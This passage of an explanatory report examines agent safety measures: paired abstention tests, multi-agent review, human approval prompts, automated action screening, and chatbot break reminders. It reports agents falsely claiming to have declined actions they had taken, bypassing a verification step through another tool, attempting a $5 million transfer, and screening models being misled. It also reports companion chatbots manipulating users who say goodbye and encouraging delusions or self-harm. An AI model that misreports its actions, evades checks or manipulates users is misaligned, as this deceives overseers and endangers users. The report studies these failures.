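Testing each agent on both safe and unsafe versions of a task shows whether it can tell them apart. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of simulated tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should carry out one version, but refuse or ask about the other because something is missing, contradictory or dangerous. It earns credit for a pair only if it gets both right, so an agent that always quits or never quits scores zero.

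The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should have done, but only 59% of those they should have declined. The test predates the leading models of late 2026. These may do better, but being more capable at the tasks wouldn't guarantee it, because models that completed more tasks weren't meaningfully better at stopping when they should.

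In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight and only then pointed out the contradiction. Some agents claimed to have declined an action they had already taken. These false claims occurred in 2.6% of the runs in which the agent should have held back, and in about 10% of GPT-5.1's runs on tasks that involved changing something, such as sending money. Anyone who read only the agent's last message would count these runs as successful refusals.

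In 74% of the failures where the problem came to light during the task, the warning sign had already appeared in a tool's output. As in the cybersecurity incidents, the agent didn't always act on a relevant fact in its context.

The agents also didn't take more care when more was at stake. They held back correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of those that only asked for information. A developer therefore can't rely on the model to slow down before an irreversible step. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required verification by using a different tool. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have stopped, and the only check that blocked the transfer was the simulated account's balance, which was too low.

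### When agents review each other

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, which could catch each other's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

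The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's did. The gap was 36 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 59 points with Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested.

Mutual review didn't reliably close the gap, even though a programmer couldn't finish a part until a reviewer approved it. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system made little difference, and a group chat helped only some models. In the formula, e was high, but d must have been low for a fault that appears only when all the parts run together.

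Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to each other. The teams were less likely to run the finished program on patient data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick people. When an agent on a team did discover this, it was less likely to try to fix the problem. After the researchers adjusted for these three differences, the gap shrank by 84%.

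Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. This helped most models on the sepsis task, though unevenly. The most reliable arrangement added a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work, and it brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent. Giving every programmer the same responsibility and permissions did not reliably help, so the lead's authority can't fully explain the benefit. Giving the job to one agent also seems to matter.

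In the other programming job, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the Mythos Preview teams were only 3 points behind a single agent, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gaps less well. All the models came from Anthropic, and the jobs involved a trade-off between safety and cost rather than a dispute that could escalate.

The same thing could still go wrong in the lamp dispute if the company used one agent to write to the seller, another to keep the delivery records and a third to fill in forms. A reviewer who saw only the fraud form could find it correctly completed but couldn't tell whether the accusation was true. The company would need to make one agent responsible for checking that, with access to all the records and the power to withdraw the report.

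## Does asking a person to approve each risky step help?

A company can also require a person to approve risky steps. In the lamp dispute, the software would hold the fraud report until an employee clicked "approve" or "deny". This binding check works only if the employee notices that something is wrong. Most of the evidence on how people respond to such prompts comes from coding agents.

### How approval prompts work

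Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before changing any file or running any command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, asks less often. It works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands without asking. By default, it needs approval for anything that reaches outside the sandbox, such as a network connection (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

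In both products, software outside the model triggers the prompt. ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and fill in forms, relies partly on the model to ask. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the model to ask before steps such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In tests, it asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in at least 99.9% of the most serious ones, such as payments. The tests did not measure whether users caught the agent's mistakes. On sensitive sites, separate software also paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation.

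The person approving a step often sees very little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and some contain only the question "Allow this action?" *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. The equivalent in the lamp dispute would be asking the employee to approve "submit form" without showing the accusation or the photographs.

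Users can usually allow an action once, allow all similar actions from then on, or refuse. After a refusal, agents look for another way to do the task, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. The practitioners also described agents that did more than asked while staying within their permissions. A purchasing agent with standing permission to send email could threaten a seller without triggering an approval request.

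Some products ask for approval less often than their settings suggest. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents. When set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes acted as if the user had already given permission, and once created an email draft without asking. The only way to prevent this was to block the tool entirely. The researchers found no way to set browser permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, and the agent opened Gmail without approval.

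### What a high approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve nearly every request. Anthropic put the approval rate at 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the 97% rate as a sign that many users click without reading. That may well be true, but the rate is poor evidence for it, because most requests may be harmless.

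Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests that the user refuses, and f the share of harmless requests that the user refuses. The approval rate is then

1 − hc − (1 − h)f

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and the reviewer never refuses a harmless one. A reviewer who refuses every harmful request (c = 1) approves 99% of requests, and one who approves everything (c = 0) approves 100%, so their approval rates differ by only one percentage point.

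Harmful requests seem to be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million agent actions and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work, so they clearly read some of them. But they may reject a plan because it is disappointing rather than dangerous, so the rejections don't show how carefully they check commands.

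Changes with experience are just as ambiguous. Newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That approach is reasonable for file edits, which a programmer can usually undo, but stepping in would be too late if the agent had already sent a fraud report.

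### What happened when testers saw a dangerous command

To measure c, researchers have to know which requests are harmful. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the study software replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated screening blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

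The testers had little to lose because they were working in a test environment. People would probably look harder at a command that could destroy their own work. Anthropic also published the result while promoting the product that replaces the prompts. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

By the same figures, these reviewers would have added little as a second layer. The screening let 116 dangerous commands through, and the reviewers refused only 6 of those. Together, the screening and the reviewers would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the screening alone.

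People may also become less careful over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

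The agents' code may have improved, though, because developers updated the agents during the study. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the better explanation because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less, but better code would also need fewer comments. The study's most useful finding for enforced pauses may be that longer waits before review didn't come with more comments. The median gap between submission and review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code sat in a queue.

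Users' accounts are consistent with habituation. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. Of the 16 agent users studied in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 incident reports involved users who had turned on automatic approval.

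### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing is a design technique meant to make people think before they accept a computer's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but it misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the three forcing designs, participants had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, make their own choice first, or click a button to see it.

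The table shows which ingredient people chose to replace when the AI was wrong.

| Design | Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. For the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, agreement with wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. Across all the questions, people did about equally well with and without forcing.

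The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a plain 30-second wait may have worked about as well as having to choose first. But participants could study the meal during the wait, before they knew the AI's answer. A delay on an approval prompt comes after the person has seen what the agent wants to do, so it may not encourage independent thought in the same way.

Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study found the forcing designs more complex but liked them only slightly less than immediate suggestions, and they liked having no AI least, although the study is often cited for showing that people dislike the designs that help them most. The more someone liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its prompts by user satisfaction could therefore choose less safe ones.

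Later results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving feedback, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who considered changes, but no group differed significantly from the control group.

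Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless recommend the questions about assumptions. But after they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower with those questions than with none. Because the two analyses give opposite results, the experiment is weak evidence for either design.

Forcing can also fail when the stakes are higher. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements about violence. It also cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This suggests making approval prompts easier to check. For example, an employee who sees the photographs of the lamps next to the accusation can spot the contradiction in seconds.

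### Two hundred prompts or five

Suppose the purchasing agent proposes 200 actions a day and one of them is harmful. The employee can spend ten minutes a day on careful checks. Each takes two minutes and catches a harmful action 90% of the time. Every other prompt gets a glance, which takes almost no time and catches 5%, about the rate for Anthropic's testers late in a session. The employee can't tell beforehand which prompts deserve care. (Checking all 200 carefully would take six hours and 40 minutes.)

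If the software shows all 200, the employee checks five carefully and glances at 195. The chance of catching the harmful action is

(5/200 × 0.9) + (195/200 × 0.05) ≈ 7%

Now suppose the software shows the person only the five riskiest actions and lets the other 195 go ahead. If the harmful action is among the five 90% of the time, and the person catches it 90% of the time when it is shown, the overall chance of catching it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The table also lists two ways this could go wrong.

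| What the employee sees | Harmful action is among the prompts | Employee catches it if shown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 actions | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| Five riskiest, checked carefully | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Five at random, checked carefully | 2.5% | 90% | 2% |
| Five riskiest, glanced at | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

Cutting the number of prompts from 200 to five can therefore make things worse unless the software picks out the risky actions and the employee uses the spare time to check them. Nobody has shown that people who see five prompts a day keep checking them carefully for months. They may, because almost one in five of these prompts would be harmful, compared with one in 200 before, so people would have to refuse often enough to stay used to it.

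Five prompts a day could be a realistic target. If the same share of the agent's actions were irreversible as in Anthropic's sample, it would take fewer than two irreversible actions a day. But a rule that required approval only for irreversible actions would miss the threat to post bad reviews, because the company could still withdraw it.

### Letting a model do the screening

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated screening, which it calls auto mode, the default for Claude Code on most of its subscription plans. In October, it announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps. Edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check, while a separate model judges riskier steps. That model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which could mislead it. A blocked agent may try a safer approach, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a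 session, the software refers the matter to the user.

Automated screening can save people many interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's internal use of a similar system. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have needed a person's approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

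Screening also has to be compared with what people actually do. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and many users have set rules that allow almost any command. For these users, a model that catches most dangerous actions replaces very little human review. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But different people used the two modes for different work, so screening may not explain the whole gap.

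The strongest evidence against relying on a model to screen an agent's actions comes from the developers' own tests. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the screening blocked only 0.4% of ordinary commands from its staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent going too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the project's history, or a request to "recover the money" as permission for the fraud report.

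Some risks may get past this kind of screening. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewing model into approving commands. They also warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where nothing checks it. Users also may not know who is making the decision. Michael and Roesner argue that products must make it clear when a model approves actions, and the email draft that Claude created under "Needs approval" is an example of why.

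Developers can remove many approval prompts without asking a model to judge each action. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. If too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation recommends adjusting the sandbox first, and allowing specific commands rather than broad groups. An AI purchasing agent could likewise read order records and draft messages freely, as long as it couldn't send anything without a check.

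Although auto mode is the default, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An employee should likewise review every fraud accusation before the agent sends it, whether through the payment company's form or by email. The employee should see the order record and photographs beside the accusation, and have enough time to examine them and the authority to drop the claim.

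## Do break reminders and time limits make long chats safer?

A company can have an employee check an agent's riskiest steps, but a private chat usually has no third person to do this. The user decides when to stop, and when a chat is going badly, the user's judgement may be part of the problem. Chatbot companies and lawmakers have responded with break reminders and limits on use. ChatGPT suggests a break after a long session, the companion app Character.AI has closed its open-ended chats to minors, and California will soon require time limits for children.

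### How a long chat can escalate on both sides

In an invented example, a man who has barely slept for a week tells a chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him. The chatbot replies that this must be frightening and asks what he has seen. He mentions a parked van, and they discuss it. A hundred messages later he is surer than before, because something that sounds intelligent has taken him seriously all night. The model bases its next reply on the transcript, which is now full of messages written as if the spying were real. By the time he writes that he is going next door to confront the neighbours, the model is less likely to warn him, and he is less likely to listen if it does.

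In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, the chatbot first refers a suicidal user to a hotline, but much later in the same chat gives an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice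 as long as after other messages. Affection may keep people chatting, or people already absorbed in a chat may become more affectionate.

The researchers also found 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of them, and encouraged or assisted self-harm after 9.9%. All 19 people had come to harm, so these rates can't be applied to ordinary users.

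*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of conversation length. The researchers took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 such users' chats and had newer models write the next reply at each of the user's turns. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. The two figures may not come from exactly the same excerpts, because some excerpts had fewer than 350 messages before them.

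The researchers also ran an analysis that accounted for how often the chatbot had behaved badly earlier in the transcript. Each additional 100 messages still raised the share of replies that encouraged delusions by about 4 percentage points and lowered the share that discouraged harm by about the same amount, so the models weren't only imitating the earlier replies.

Models may also recognise that a user is distressed without acting on it. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and Varadarajan (2026) ran pairs of simulated conversations with six models. The user was distressed in both conversations but had delusions in only one. The models recognised the distress about equally often in both, yet they took protective steps, such as suggesting help, up to 4.5 times less often when the user had delusions. The failures grew as the model accepted more of the user's premises, but sympathy for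 the user's feelings didn't explain them. Agents show a similar gap between their verdicts and their actions.

### What the OpenAI and MIT trial tested

In the best-known experiment on everyday chatbot use, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages the rest of someone's life.

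Because of the random assignment, the trial provides some evidence about the effects of voices and topics. At the same amount of daily use, people with the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of emotional dependence, and people with the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower. These differences are small, and the adjustment for time makes them harder to interpret because the voices led people to chat for longer, at 5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text.

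The researchers did not randomise how long people chatted beyond the five-minute minimum. Those who chose to chat longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and with less contact with other people, even after adjustment for their scores at the start. This doesn't show that time limits would help, because something that happened during the month, such as a break-up, could have made people lonelier and given them a reason to chat more. In that case, a limit would have taken away some company without removing the cause of the loneliness.

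The trial also provides little evidence about very long chats, because participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. It had no group without a chatbot, so the season could have caused the small average fall in loneliness over the month.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did include such a group. Its researchers randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. They found no significant difference between the two groups' social lives, though ten minutes a day is light use.

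Evidence on heavier users is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and heard back from 439 about a year later. People who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. Nearly two thirds of the sample didn't return, though the researchers corrected for this statistically. Unhappy people may also be more likely to keep a chatbot companion. To find out whether shorter use helps, researchers would have to randomly assign time limits to some people who already chat for hours.

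### From a polite suggestion to a closed chat

ChatGPT's reminder is the mildest intervention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI showed a pop-up that reads, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" Its two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither is labelled as a way to end the chat. The user can dismiss the message with one click, so it isn't an enforced pause. It works like an advisory check, but the software assesses only the length of the session.

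A time limit is stronger if the user can't lift it. Character.AI went further than a time limit in October 2025, when it announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats with its characters by late November. Until then, it capped their use at two hours a day. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos.

Some models can end a conversation. Anthropic gave two Claude models this ability in August 2025, for rare cases when a user remains abusive or keeps making harmful requests after several refusals. Its main reason was to protect the model, not the user, from possible harm. The user can't continue the closed chat but can start another immediately.

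How strongly an intervention restricts the user is a separate matter from how much it changes the model's next reply.

| Intervention | Can the user keep chatting? | What the next reply is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | Yes, after one click | The same transcript |
| Daily time limit | Only on another app or the next day | The same transcript, if the user reopens the chat |
| Routing to another model | Yes | The same transcript, read by a different model |
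| New chat | Yes | The new messages and anything the app remembers |
| Model ends the chat | Yes, in a new chat | The new messages and anything the app remembers |

The sleepless man might come back calmer after a time limit keeps him away for a day. But if he reopens the old chat, the model's context will still contain a hundred messages about the spying neighbours.

### What the laws require

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). All of these laws require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer suicidal users to help. Only some require repeated notices during a long chat.

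| Rule | Who it protects | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| New York, in force since November 2025 | All users | State at the start of a chat, and at least every three hours, that the user isn't talking to a human |
| California, in force since January 2026 | Users the company knows are minors | Remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human |
| California, replacing that reminder in 2027 | Minors | Set time limits by default |
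| China, draft of December 2025 | All users | Remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use |

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires "a clear and conspicuous notification to the user at least every three hours" that "reminds the user to take a break", which New York's notice doesn't have to do. China's internet regulator proposed a pop-up or similar prompt for services that imitate human personalities. In all three cases, the user can read the message and keep chatting.

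California's new law, known as Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, is stricter. It takes effect in January 2027, and most duties start in July (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The law will also impose time limits for minors (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). According to the California State Senate, only a parent can change the default settings.

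A June version of the bill set the limits at one hour per conversation and two hours a day, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) shows that legislators amended the bill twice in August, so the limits in the signed law may differ.

A limit on each conversation would miss some of the danger, because a user can return to the same delusion in dozens of short chats. In the logs of the 19 harmed users, the median conversation had 14 messages, although some extremely long ones raised the average to about 82 (391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations). A limit on total daily use would catch more of these repeated short chats.

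In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns against copying ineffective social media rules, such as blanket bans, and against cutting children off from useful tools. Ambrose, who works for a technology-policy think tank, prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Time limits that a parent can change fall somewhere between these two approaches.

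### What breaks have done in gambling and on phones

No one appears to have published an experiment that randomly gave some chatbot users a break or a time limit and then measured distress, delusions or self-harm. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting its break reminders, but its announcements don't give the share of people who stop chatting after seeing one.

The closest chatbot experiment, *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), had 24 people do short writing tasks with six deliberately awkward versions of a chatbot. One hid each answer until the user moved a slider, then hid it again after 15 seconds. All six versions made the work slower and harder, and people felt that the result was more their own. Chen and Gero also considered long waits before each answer, but dropped the idea because it seemed punitive in a quick exchange.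 They noted that such delays might suit products meant to discourage use. Their study can't show whether the delays would help someone in distress.

Gambling is a closer comparison in one respect, because people can get absorbed and lose track of time. In *Breaks in Play* (Blaszczynski and colleagues, 2016), 141 university students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes, then had no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. Breaks didn't reduce the craving to continue, and the eight-minute break increased it. Someone who stops during an exciting game may spend the break thinking about the next hand, just as an angry clerk may spend the day rereading the seller's refusals.

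Real gamblers' behaviour provides better evidence on longer breaks. In *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, Hopfgartner and colleagues compared compulsory breaks of 90 seconds, five minutes and 15 minutes among customers of Norway's state gambling company. Players stayed away disproportionately longer after the 15-minute break than after the shorter ones. Adding personal feedback about their gambling had no clear extra effect. The company's records can't show whether players spent the time on a rival site, and players who stay away longer don't necessarily lose less money overall.

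TikTok's experience suggests that time limits do very little when users can lift them themselves. In 2023 the app began prompting teenagers after 60 minutes of use a day, and those aged 13 to 17 could continue by entering a passcode. Internal documents made public through a Kentucky lawsuit in 2024 showed that in tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of 1.4%. According to NPR, TikTok judged the tool partly by whether it improved public trust, and a project manager wrote that reducing time spent was not the goal. A prompt designed to reduce use might have worked better.

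A short delay had a much larger effect in a study of "one sec", an app that makes people wait and take a breath before another app opens, then asks whether they still want to open it. Grüning and colleagues (2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. The users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open an app, and they made 37% fewer attempts in the sixth week than in the first.

These people had installed the delay because they wanted to use their phones less, and the study had no comparison group. But the researchers also ran an experiment with 500 people to measure the effect of each part of the design. A button to abandon the attempt had the largest effect, the wait had a smaller one, and a message encouraging reflection made no clear difference. If the same holds for chatbots, ChatGPT's reminder would probably work better with a button that closes the chat.

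One sec also interrupts people before they start. A break reminder comes when someone is already deep in a conversation, as the blackjack players were in their game, so it may be easier to ignore.

| Intervention | Could people skip it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks in simulated blackjack | No | Craving rose after the eight-minute break |
| Compulsory breaks at a Norwegian gambling company | No, except by using another site | Players stayed away disproportionately longer after 15 minutes |
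| TikTok's 60-minute prompt | Yes, with a passcode | 1.4% less time a day |
| "one sec" delay | Not the delay, but they could open the app afterwards | People gave up 36% of attempts |

Even strict limits can fail if people get around them. In 2019, China limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play from before and after the change, and found no credible evidence that heavy play had become less common. They couldn't separate children's accounts from adults', so they may have missed a fall among children. Children were also known to get around limits by playing on adults' accounts.

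Chatbot users can switch even more easily, since many free chatbots do much the same thing. A teenager who reaches the limit on one app can open another, claim to be an adult and paste in the earlier conversation. California's law is meant to make lying about age harder by relying on an age signal from the phone's operating system. Where that signal isn't available, Eichen and Leong say the proposed standard would reject a user's own statement of age. Even with these checks, each app would presumably count only the time spent on that app.

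### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

When a user says goodbye to take a suggested break, the companion chatbot may give a reply designed to keep them there. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. About two in five received a manipulative reply, such as a complaint that the user was leaving too soon, a hint that the chatbot had something to show them, or a suggestion that it would suffer alone.

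The researchers then tested these replies in controlled chats. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked with a companion for 15 minutes, were told the required time was over, and received either a neutral answer to their goodbye or one of five manipulative ones. Across the experiments, manipulation increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. The 14-fold figure somewhat exaggerates the practical effect, because people who get a neutral answer usually leave almost at once, but even a few extra minutes work against the purpose of a break reminder.

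These replies are a problem for any pause that relies on the user to leave. A reminder every three hours is unlikely to work if the character begs the user to stay after every goodbye. A hard limit avoids the problem because software outside the model closes the chat before the character can answer.

Lawmakers have also started to regulate what chatbots say. The June version of Adam's Law would have barred chatbots from discouraging breaks or suggesting that children need to return often. In October 2026, New York passed a second law that will ban a dozen "unsafe" features in chats with minors starting in January, including flattery and claims to have real emotions, as ABC News reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). China's draft would forbid emotional companions from obstructing a user who wants to leave. These rules don't depend on how long a chat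 lasts, but they could shorten chats by removing some of what prolongs them.

### Changing what the model reads

A break affects the user, while a fresh context affects the model. The 30.0% and 41.1% in *DelusionEval* illustrate the difference. If someone in a long chat sends ten messages about suicide and the model fails to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, it gives about 4.1 bad replies. The table uses an illustrative assumption that a night's rest would halve the number of such messages.

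| Change | Messages about suicide | Failure rate | Expected bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 41.1% | 4.1 |
| Break for the user | 5 | 41.1% | 2.1 |
| Shorter context | 10 | 30.0% | 3.0 |
| Both | 5 | 30.0% | 1.5 |

The 30% figure comes from excerpts that still contained up to 20 messages of a troubled conversation. A completely new chat might be safer because it contains none of the model's earlier agreement, or less safe because the warning signs are gone. If the sleepless man opens a new chat and asks only how to get into a locked house, nothing in that chat connects the request to his neighbours.

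OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that preserve earlier signs of danger without the rest of the transcript. ChatGPT can use them in later chats for a limited time. OpenAI reported that its updates improved safe responses by 39% in multi-conversation tests involving suicide and self-harm, and by 52% in those involving harm to others. It didn't give the rates before and after, so it's unclear how many failures remain. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some false information could carry over into a new chat.

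Privacy rules can conflict with this approach. Adam's Law requires chatbots to turn off memory between conversations by default for children. That may stop a delusion from carrying over into the next chat, but depending on how regulators interpret the rule, it could also leave the model without a record that the child talked about suicide yesterday.

Users can also restore the old context themselves, and a very attached user may do so in the first message of a new conversation. One of the 19 people in the chat-log study had the chatbot write a message describing its supposed personality, then pasted that message into new conversations to bring "her" back.

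Routing a chat to another model changes the replies without removing anything from the chat. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that ChatGPT would move sensitive conversations from some models to safer ones. *DelusionEval* suggests that the choice of model can matter more than the length of the context. Given the same excerpts, GPT-5.4 encouraged or expressed delusions in 15.6% of its replies, GPT-4o in about 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64.1%. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant cases, compared with 13.2% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. These gaps are much larger than the 11-point difference from adding 350 messages.

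A newer or larger model isn't always safer. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed closeness to the user in 27.0% of replies, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning made no clear difference for GPT-5.4. Developers have since released stronger models, so a company would need to run tests with long transcripts on the models it uses.

OpenAI says its models have improved in long chats. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. This estimate is hard to compare with the results of *DelusionEval*, which used real transcripts and scored different behaviour. The two results don't necessarily conflict, but they are a reason not to rely on a single test.

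Routing also works only if software recognises which chats need it. Aquilina and colleagues found that telling models to assess the user's distress made their responses worse when the user had delusions. More specific instructions about delusions and how to respond to them closed the gap, but they depended on a classifier that was unreliable for the models that most needed help. *AI Psychosis* (2026) argues for monitoring the course of a whole conversation, since harmless-looking replies can add up to a harmful pattern. Such monitoring might detect that the talk about the van has been getting more frightening for hours, which a timer can't distinguish from an evening of homework.

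### Cutting off someone in crisis

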